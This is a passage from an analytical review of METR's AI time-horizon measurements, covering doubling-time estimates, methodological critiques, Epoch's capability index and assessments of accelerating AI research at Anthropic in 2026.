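The 828-day figure is very uncertain because the interval for GPT-4o runs from 3 to 10 minutes. But even at 10 minutes, each doubling would have taken 281 days, so progress on these tasks was slower in the year after GPT-4 than before it. This lull explains much of the difference in doubling time between METR's windows. A fit that starts in 2024 is steeper than one that starts in 2023 and includes the lull, because it begins near the lull's end, when horizons were still low.

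A single straight line fits the middle of this record badly. A line from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 would pass through 40 minutes in May 2024, when GPT-4o's horizon was 5 minutes. The long-run fit can still have a high R² because the horizon grew by a factor of almost 10,000 between those two models.

The rapid growth after May 2024 was more than catching up after the lull, because recent models are far above the old trend line. If the pace from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had continued, the horizon would have been 76 minutes in November 2025, less than a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's. By November 2026 it would have been about four hours, a tenth of a work week.

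The points fit a change to a faster, roughly constant pace around mid-2024 better than they fit a continuous acceleration, which could also put recent models above the old line. They are too noisy to rule out a gentle curve. If progress were accelerating continuously, each doubling should take less time than the one before, and since mid-2024 that hasn't happened. The doubling time was 80 days up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 113 days over the rest of 2025, and at most 125 days from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, if the two suites are comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a much faster step, but its interval is wide enough to include no progress at all.

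Epoch AI's tests on later data are consistent with this. They favoured curves with a speed-up but did not establish a single growth rate. Epoch's composite index of many benchmarks also began rising faster around 2024, so the change is not confined to METR's tasks.

### Reading the trend year by year

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written just after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 to that point, 185 for 2024, and 210 for the whole record. By these estimates, progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate. But Greenblatt thought the data were also consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by a return to nearly the old pace.

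The 185-day doubling time for 2024 seems to conflict with METR's much shorter doubling times for models since 2024, but much of the gap depends on which model the year's growth is measured from. At the beginning of 2024, the best model was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, with a TH1 horizon of 8.5 minutes, and at the end it was o1, with 39 minutes. That is 2.2 doublings in a year, or about 167 days each. A line through only the models released in 2024 leaves out the end of the lull, because it starts in March with Claude 3 Opus, which had a horizon of 6.4 minutes. From there to o1 is 2.6 doublings in nine months, or 106 days each.

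Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning could plausibly raise time horizons to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt therefore expected doubling times of about 170 days over the next two years and saw little sign of superexponential growth in the data. Greenblatt still expected superexponential growth to matter eventually, because an AI with all the skills needed for tasks that take a few months might also be able to do tasks that take years.

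Later results count against the single-jump reading, though it was reasonable when only four months of models had followed o3. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon with 170-day doublings gives about 15 hours in November 2026, or 24 hours from its higher TH1.1 horizon, both well short of a work week. TH1.1 horizons grew from o3's 121 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in a little over seven months, or 1.4 doublings at about 159 days each. So Greenblatt was right that progress slowed after o3, but it was still faster than before 2024, and the TH2 doubling time doesn't suggest that it kept slowing.

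### What might have caused the break

Many people attribute the faster pace to reinforcement learning, particularly to reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This explanation fits METR's tasks, which are mostly software, where a program can check the answers. It also roughly fits the timing, since OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024.

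Between May and October 2024, the best TH1 horizon rose from GPT-4o's 9 minutes to 29 minutes through two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither was a reasoning model in this sense, so o1's long written reasoning cannot have started the rise. Anthropic may have trained them with reinforcement learning on code, so reinforcement learning may still have contributed to the early part of the rise.

Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model needs to improve relatively little to cross that range. This could explain part of the very fast growth in 2024, but not the growth in 2025, when horizons were already beyond 30 minutes and still doubled much faster than before the break.

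Joel Becker, writing on joelbkr, doubts that reinforcement learning is the main cause and suggests other reasons for the apparent kink. One is that METR's most informative tasks have come to resemble the tasks companies train their models on, because both need an easy, automatic way to check the result. On this account, the measured progress is real but covers a shrinking share of possible work, and a more representative set of tasks would show a shallower slope.

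Companies' internal use of AI provides some support for this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that task horizons in real work there are far shorter than benchmark extrapolations suggest, and that OpenAI's have grown more slowly. But METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, and Becker calls the rates of increase "strikingly similar". If training had sped up progress on only a narrow set of tasks, we would expect the slopes to differ more between fields.

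This explanation is also compatible with the one based on reinforcement learning, because training on tasks that a program can check should raise scores on other tasks of that kind faster than it raises general ability. Becker accepts that reinforcement learning may have changed the pace for the kind of task METR measures. The disagreement is about how far the gains carry over to other work, which METR's software tasks can't settle.

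Becker also suggests that the harder tasks favour AI because the agent can check its score often, as it can on RE-Bench. An agent can try hundreds of small changes and keep those that raise the score, while a person runs out of patience or time. As models improve, more of the evidence about them comes from such tasks, which would steepen the line.

The change from TH1 to TH1.1 partly tests whether RE-Bench inflated recent horizons. The seven RE-Bench tasks made up half of the 14 long tasks in TH1 but at most 7 of the 31 in TH1.1, because all the additions came from HCAST. If RE-Bench had inflated the horizons, reducing its share should have lowered them, but the horizon of every recent model in METR's comparison rose. Frequent scoring on RE-Bench is therefore probably not the main cause of the faster doubling, although some of the added HCAST tasks may give similar feedback.

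Becker's remaining suggestion is that the faster doubling is due to chance. With only about 20 effective data points, a run of good models can look like a new trend. On TH1 this was easy to believe because the interval for models from 2023 onwards included the long-run figure of 196 days. On TH1.1 the interval's upper end is 161 days, below that figure. But METR gets these intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they don't allow for luck in which models companies released, or for choosing a starting date after seeing the graph. More data is the best check on this. Becker says chance becomes less plausible as results come in, and nearly a year of results since January 2026 has stayed well above the old trend line.

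If reinforcement learning did change the pace, Becker would separate general progress from progress in particular fields. Pre-training improves almost every ability because its text is so varied, while post-training improves the abilities that companies choose to train. As an example, Becker suggests a general doubling time of six months, with faster progress in the chosen fields. Two of METR's 4.1 doublings per year since 2024 would then be general, and the other 2.1 would come from companies' focus on software and AI research, which they could later shift to other fields.

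### Could the faster pace be temporary?

A developer can increase the compute for reinforcement learning quickly while it is a small part of the total. Suppose it starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold each year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share would rise to 2.5% after one year, 6% after two, 16% after three, 39% after four and 98% after five. From then on it could grow no faster than the total, and any progress that depended on its faster growth would slow down.

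The figures in this example are only illustrative, and faster growth would bring the limit sooner. A slowdown could also start well before the limit. In the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says reinforcement learning could bring diminishing returns if the base model isn't improving, and he thinks GPT-5 probably did not have a much better base model than its predecessors. A developer could postpone this by resuming progress in pre-training, as OpenAI appears to have done in 2026.

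If the faster pace ended, models would keep the gains they had already made. If time horizons doubled every 110 days for two years and then returned to the old growth rate, they would stay nearly eight times as long as on the old trend, or about 19 months ahead of it.

By November 2026, METR's doubling time had not returned to its earlier, slower pace. The cause of the faster progress may also have changed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads a METR investigation of Anthropic as evidence that AI's own contribution to research is now keeping progress fast. If so, progress would not have to slow when reinforcement learning reaches its share of the compute budget.

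## How far the line depends on the method of measurement

All these doubling times depend on how METR turns passes and failures into hours. METR publishes most of its run-by-run results, so outsiders have redone the analysis in several ways, and METR's staff have also tested their choices of method. A mistake in the method can affect the level of the line, its slope, or the meaning of its vertical axis.

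The level is the easiest to get wrong, and it matters least for the pace of progress. The slope is wrong only if the error changes with the length of the task. Suppose that

true length = k × (measured length)^γ

Suppose the true horizon is k times the measured horizon raised to the power γ. Changing k moves the line up or down on a log scale but leaves the doubling time the same. Changing γ changes the slope, because each doubling of the measured horizon is γ doublings of the true one. The true doubling time is therefore the measured one divided by γ. For example, suppose METR's estimates are right for one-minute tasks, but the tasks it estimates at 16 hours really take 4. Going from one minute to 16 hours takes 9.9 doublings, and going from one minute to 4 hours takes 7.9, so γ is 7.9/9.9, or 0.80. A measured doubling time of 131 days would then correspond to a true one of 164 days.

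If the whole fourfold error arose between one hour and 16 hours, the four doublings in that range would be only two, and growth there would be half as fast as it looked. So this kind of error could distort the recent trend much more than the trend since 2019.

### Errors in the human times

In the January 2026 METR note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa argues that even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But Kwa also reports an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR has no measured human times for most of its longest tasks. If its guesses are consistently too long or too short, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

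ErnestScribbler's robustness check changed the doubling time by less than 10%. In that check, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans widened the intervals on the time horizons by only 14%. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. That shift equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

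Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. According to Kwa, METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. METR also uses the geometric mean to average the times of successful attempts, and the ordinary mean would be about 25% longer. Both choices affect the line's level much more than its slope.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the slope, because only METR has the data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its time estimates for those tasks are too low compared with those for the easy ones. Correcting this would raise the estimates for the harder tasks, so progress would be faster than METR's line shows.

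Random errors in task times can also change the line's slope if they affect the newest models' results more than the older ones'. In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, the statistician Alexander Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's guesses are within a factor of 4. With errors this large, many of the longest recorded times are probably too long by chance, and only the strongest models' results depend on those tasks.

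Barry tried to remove the effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. This would lengthen the average doubling time between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from about 138 days to 151. The correction is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. A cruder check, which counts every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowers recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

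### The shape of the success curve

One weakness of METR's logistic curve is that a model's 50% horizon can get shorter when the model does better on easy tasks. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, which then takes longer to fall to 50%. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

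Barry tried eleven other ways to fit the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave recent models 50% horizons up to 35% shorter than METR's curve does, but still within METR's wide intervals.

Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted the results best. Under that curve, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two horizons must double at the same pace.

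Toby Ord, in the essay on half-lives that converted the gap between the two horizons into a delay, proposed a simpler curve with a possible explanation behind it. Suppose a long task is a chain of steps, a mistake in any step ruins the whole task, and the chance of a mistake is the same for each minute of human work. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the model's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's figure of 15.

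Ord later accepted that the failure rate is probably not constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull, in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that it fell for every model. The Weibull replaces t/h with (t/h)^K, and K was around 0.6 for most models. These are the results of the three curves for a model with a 59-minute horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
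|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11% |
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 51 seconds | 0.4% |
| Weibull, K = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |

The curves agree at 50% success by construction, are within about a factor of two at 80%, and differ very widely at 99%. In Barry's tests, the Weibull predicted held-out results about as well as METR's logistic, so we can't use the data to choose between their 99% figures. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and that far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors.

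The average failure rate can fall over time even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the risky ones account for most of the early failures, so the average falls even if each task has a constant rate. Repeated runs support this explanation, because a model usually either passes a given task every time or fails it every time. We wouldn't expect that if its failures were mostly random slips.

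Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the constant-rate curve on 50 computational maths problems from a public website. They sorted each model's problems into six groups by human solving time and compared the group averages with the curve. The median R² across 22 model set-ups was 0.92. For GPT-5.4, the best-covered model, the 50% horizon was 4.07 hours with the constant-rate curve and 4.28 hours with the logistic curve, so the choice of curve hardly affected it.

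This modestly supports the curve but gives less support to the explanation. With eight groups instead of six, GPT-5.4's half-life rises to 5.01 hours. Holmes and Schmitt also dropped any group in which a model solved nothing, which excludes the hard problems where the three curves differ most. They point out that solving a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding a single mathematical idea, after which little can go wrong, so it isn't natural to describe the work as a chain of steps.

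### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

All these curves assume that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same kind of rule across the whole range. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and let the data determine how difficulty rises with length. Their simpler model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each AI model has its own ability α, and all of them share the steepness β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes the logistic curve with shared steepness that did best in Barry's tests. METR's original formula also uses a straight line, but gives each AI model its own steepness. Nguyen and Fithian require only that f is smooth and never falls. A second, fuller statistical model gives every task its own difficulty, scattered around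 f, and allows for related tasks and for repeated runs tending to give the same result.

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both cover the same height on METR's graph. For example, if difficulty rose at a quarter of its usual rate in the flat stretch, a gain in ability that doubles the horizon elsewhere would multiply it by 16 there, enough to take a model from 2 minutes to 32.

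A more flexible curve can fit existing data better without predicting new data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their two new models on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. They used four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks, which made 12 comparisons. Both new models scored better than the shared-steepness logistic on all 12, and that logistic scored better than METR's original method on 11.

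Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the new method mainly changes the middle of the plot, around the GPT-4 generation.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, without converting them into minutes. After they stretched and shifted the ability scale to match METR's, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than the new model's horizons were. An AI's ability depends on its results on all the tasks, so the flat stretch has little effect on it.

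This supports the trend but casts doubt on measuring it in hours. METR's plot seems to track general ability on these tasks well but to have misleading time labels in one part of the range. If so, the steady slope is a real pattern in the results, but the gap in difficulty between "3 minutes" and "30 minutes" is smaller than the axis suggests.

The same problem could recur with the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the straight part of f. If difficulty hardly rises between a week of work and a month, horizons will jump without an equal jump in ability. If difficulty rises more sharply, horizons will stall. Plotting each task's difficulty against its length would reveal either case, but a straight-line formula would not.

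### Exponential, or something that looks like it

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), by Jonas Moss, asks which curve the horizons follow over time. Moss used a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, and added a curve for how ability rises with release date. Four curves fitted about equally well: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic that bends upward, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. Their forecasts for 50% success were far apart:

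| Curve | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Moss's month is probably a calendar month of about 730 hours, since METR's working month of 167 hours would give an earlier date. The 125 years comes from AI Futures Project's threshold for fully automating coding. The exponential doubled every 4.3 months, in line with METR's estimate for the period since 2023.

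The choice of curve makes a difference of ten months at the first threshold and more than two and a half years at the second. Similarly, Kwa says that a single assumption about how quickly doubling times shrink can move AI Futures Project's forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

Kwa replied to Moss that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole record best. Moss added the older models but still could not tell which of the four curves fit best. All of them fit the bend around 2024 poorly. Moss did not try two straight lines with a break between them, so the analysis can't rule out the change to a faster, roughly constant pace that the sequence of models suggests.

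Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Allowing for this, Moss put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes instead of METR's 15.

Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so this variation in difficulty has already made the curve flatter. Moss accepted that METR's figure does not describe a task of typical difficulty. Barry had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimates of human task times as real differences in difficulty. Two careful versions of the same method therefore put the 80% horizon on opposite sides of METR's figure, with Moss's below it. In Moss's forecasts, allowing for the variation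 delays the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve, but does not change the growth rate.

### Few tasks on public topics

*How to game the METR plot* (2025), a LessWrong post by shash42, points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. Its 59-minute horizon is a compromise between these results. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects Anthropic had avoided training on such material for safety reasons.

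METR has published descriptions of its tasks, so a developer could train on similar ones, and passing just one or two more tasks would noticeably raise its model's horizon. This could happen by accident, since AI companies already want their models to be good at cybersecurity and machine learning. Kwa agreed in the comments that the small number of tasks is one of the main limitations. In a note, Kwa adds that developers can train on anything a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real ability, METR would have to use tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on, which is hard.

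This objection is a strong reason to doubt any single time horizon. It casts doubt on the trend's slope only if the advantage grows with each generation, which is quite possible because companies have done more and more of this kind of training. The larger task suites reduce the effect of one or two lucky passes, but they don't change what companies train their models on.

shash42 also suspected that the logistic formula produces the exponential trend almost automatically, because the trend reappears if one knows only each model's overall percentage of passes. A METR employee replaced the logistic with a crude straight line and still found exponential growth. The employee's explanation was that METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that models' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. After seeing this and another reader's version without any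 formula, shash42 was "updating toward the logistic fit not mattering".

There are 16.7 doublings between 1 second and 30 hours, so if tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each gain of 6 percentage points in score would double the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 75% of the original tasks and GPT-5 passed 70%, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. So the logarithmic scale turns small gains in score into large gains in hours. But the line is straight only because scores also rose at a steady rate over time, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

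### The people who set the times

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) makes a broader attack, concluding that METR's errors are too numerous and interconnected to correct and that readers should discard the graph. METR did not comment before Transformer published the article, but its research notes and later work by others answer several of its points.

One complaint is about the people METR timed. It recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original suite has only about three successful times per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so slower workers earned more base pay, and only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. Kwa grants that top engineers would have been faster but says the important thing was to be consistent. That is a fair defence of the slope, because although slow workers make the horizons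 too long, there is no obvious reason why hourly pay would stretch long tasks much more than short ones.

Witkin argues that not all the errors are harmless in this way. METR's own maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors on jobs in a METR repository. Witkin argues that experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would compress the scale of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time. If experts took as long as contractors on one-minute tasks but were 5 times faster on eight-hour ones, a doubling time of 131 days would become 177 days. If they were 18 times faster on the eight-hour tasks, it would become 246 days, or about eight months. A correction of that size could cancel the whole apparent speed-up since 2023, but the ratios come from only five jobs, and the horizon would still grow exponentially.

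Correcting for another of Witkin's facts would change the slope in the opposite direction. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Five minutes of this is half of a ten-minute task but only about 1% of an eight-hour one. Removing it would therefore shorten the short tasks by a larger proportion, which would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster. This is evidence that METR's times are too long, as Witkin says, but not that its growth rate is too high.

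Witkin also notes that METR's intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, and predicts that including it would make the intervals enormous. When ErnestScribbler later included it, the intervals widened by 14%. That check covers random error among the people METR timed but not how different people would have done, so the complaint about the sample still applies.

The last complaint about the data is that models may have been trained on the answers. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Of those, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised answers could change the slope, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on them.

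Barry checked this on TH1.1, in which 34 of the 228 tasks have public statements and solutions. Without those tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, some upward and some downward. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that difference came from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

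Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does very well on other optimisation problems. Memorisation therefore looks unlikely to have produced the trend, but the horizon of the best model METR tested was either 7 hours or 12, depending on a handful of tasks.

### What the vertical axis measures

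Some objections would remain even if METR had timed thousands of people perfectly. Witkin argues that METR should have led with its results on the messier half of its tasks, where no model in the original paper passed more than 30%. Those tasks are closer to real work, so the horizon on them, though shorter, would be a better guide to it. But a low pass rate doesn't measure growth, and METR found similar progress on both halves. When readers pointed to similar trends on other benchmarks, Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that those benchmarks have the same faults, including guessed human times and heavy training by AI companies.

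Gregory Lewis, commenting on *How to game the METR plot*, questions whether a doubling of the time horizon means anything like a doubling in ability. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon tripled, while the share of tasks passed rose from 66% to 75%. A graph of the share passed would have made progress in 2025 look slow. Lewis doubts that an engineer who passes 75% of the tasks is three times as good as one who passes about 65%, and did not find AI three times as capable at the end of the year as at the start.

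A METR researcher replied that human time is still a natural scale, because a task one level more complex usually consists of several tasks from the level below. A trip to buy groceries, for example, includes a drive, the shopping and another drive. The researcher also agreed that a model with twice the horizon need not feel twice as good. Its user would have to step in half as often, but would have more unfamiliar code to read and a more complicated fault to find each time. The researcher guessed that on tasks much longer than the horizon, doubling it might speed up the work by a factor of only about 1.2.

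Changing the definition of the horizon can also change the slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues against defining the horizon by a fixed success rate, because people fail long tasks too. It instead uses the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human curve. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

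The faster figure is partly due to geometry, because when two curves have nearly the same slope, a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. Going by the doubling times, the crossing point moves 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon. If each curve keeps its shape, human success would only have to fall about 72% as steeply as the models' to produce that ratio. The human curve is also less reliable than the models', since it depends on the failed attempts that METR set aside because people had often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

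## Composite capability indices and the acceleration reported in 2026

METR's plot depends on one set of tasks. A composite index combines results from many benchmarks, so a quirk in any one of them matters less. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives each model a single score estimated from about 50 benchmarks. Most models have results on only a minority of these benchmarks, so a plain average would underrate a model tested mainly on the hard ones.

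### How the index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI assumes that scores follow this curve:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), or equivalently ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D)

Here, s is a model's score as a fraction of the maximum, and C is the model's ability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α is large if a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. Psychologists use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare people who sat different exams.

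Take three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 3) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| Q | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| R | not tested | 88% | 5 |

P and R have no benchmark in common, but Q took both, so its results link them and put R four units above P.

Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores. It can infer the relative slopes of two benchmarks from models tested on both. If two such models differ by 1 in ln(s/(1 − s)) on the easy benchmark and by 2 on the hard one, the hard benchmark must be twice as steep. R's 88% would then put it one unit above Q instead of two. The index scores of the newest models therefore depend on a fairly small number of overlapping results on the hardest benchmarks.

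### A scale with no natural unit

Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The zero and the size of a point are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable because of its 20-point lead, since that percentage depends on where the zero is set.

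METR's formula for time horizons has the same form, with log₂ h in place of ability and log₂ t in place of difficulty, so an ECI score corresponds to the logarithm of a time horizon. On the TH1 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 18 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. The 20-point ECI gap between them therefore corresponds to 2.9 doublings, or about 7 points per doubling. If the best models gained 7 points every year, the same progress would look linear in ECI and exponential in time horizon.

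*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* compares METR's 50% horizons with Anthropic's version of the index and finds that the logarithm of the horizon is almost linear in the score, with an R² above 0.99. It uses this relationship to predict horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview prediction is longer than any task in TH1.1, so METR could not check it with those tasks.

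It is easier to show that the slope of such an index has changed than to measure by how much. Points on the index are equal in size only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and real benchmarks follow it only roughly. If the scale stretched everything above 140 by half, steady progress would look like a 1.5-fold speed-up once models passed 140.

### Epoch AI's 2024 break

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. It fitted two straight lines to the record scores, one on each side of a break date, and compared their slopes. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Epoch AI reports that the record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that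 don't reason at length.

Epoch AI's later test of eight curves on data not used to fit them is better evidence of a speed-up. The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence, because Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 and advises caution with scores from before 2023. If the true early slope were 10 points a year instead of 8, the acceleration would be 50%.

Changes in the benchmarks could also have exaggerated the break. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are trained for. Adding these tests to the index tilts it towards the newest models' strengths. Epoch AI says that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also records a switch to a Bayesian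 statistical model for the index on 4 November 2026, so scores from before and after the switch may not match exactly.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic adapted the index in April 2026 and called the result the AECI. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic says it used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results connect the public and internal data, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

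Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, which made its score very uncertain. Near the top of a benchmark, a couple of questions can change a model's estimated ability substantially. Under the formula, a rise from 95% to 97% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 adds 0.53 units of ability, more than six times the 0.08 units added by a rise from 50% to 52%.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic kept only the models that beat all of its earlier models and fitted two straight lines to their scores. It tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the break.

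A single strong model can produce a spread like that. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and the newest model lands 5 points above the trend line. The pace is 20 points a year, or 1.3 times normal, when measured from a model released a year earlier. It is 1.7 times normal when measured from six months earlier, and 2.3 times when measured from three months earlier. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

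Anthropic also concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. Staff told interviewers that people had made the advances behind it with little help from the models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

### METR's assessment of October 2026

By autumn there were more models to measure, including unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the speed-up came from AI.

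A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR list of materials quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

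Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. However, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR calls this judgement highly uncertain and says it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

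The AECI is the main evidence METR could publish. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the interval, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

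The result surprised people who follow these trends closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

### The evidence METR could not publish

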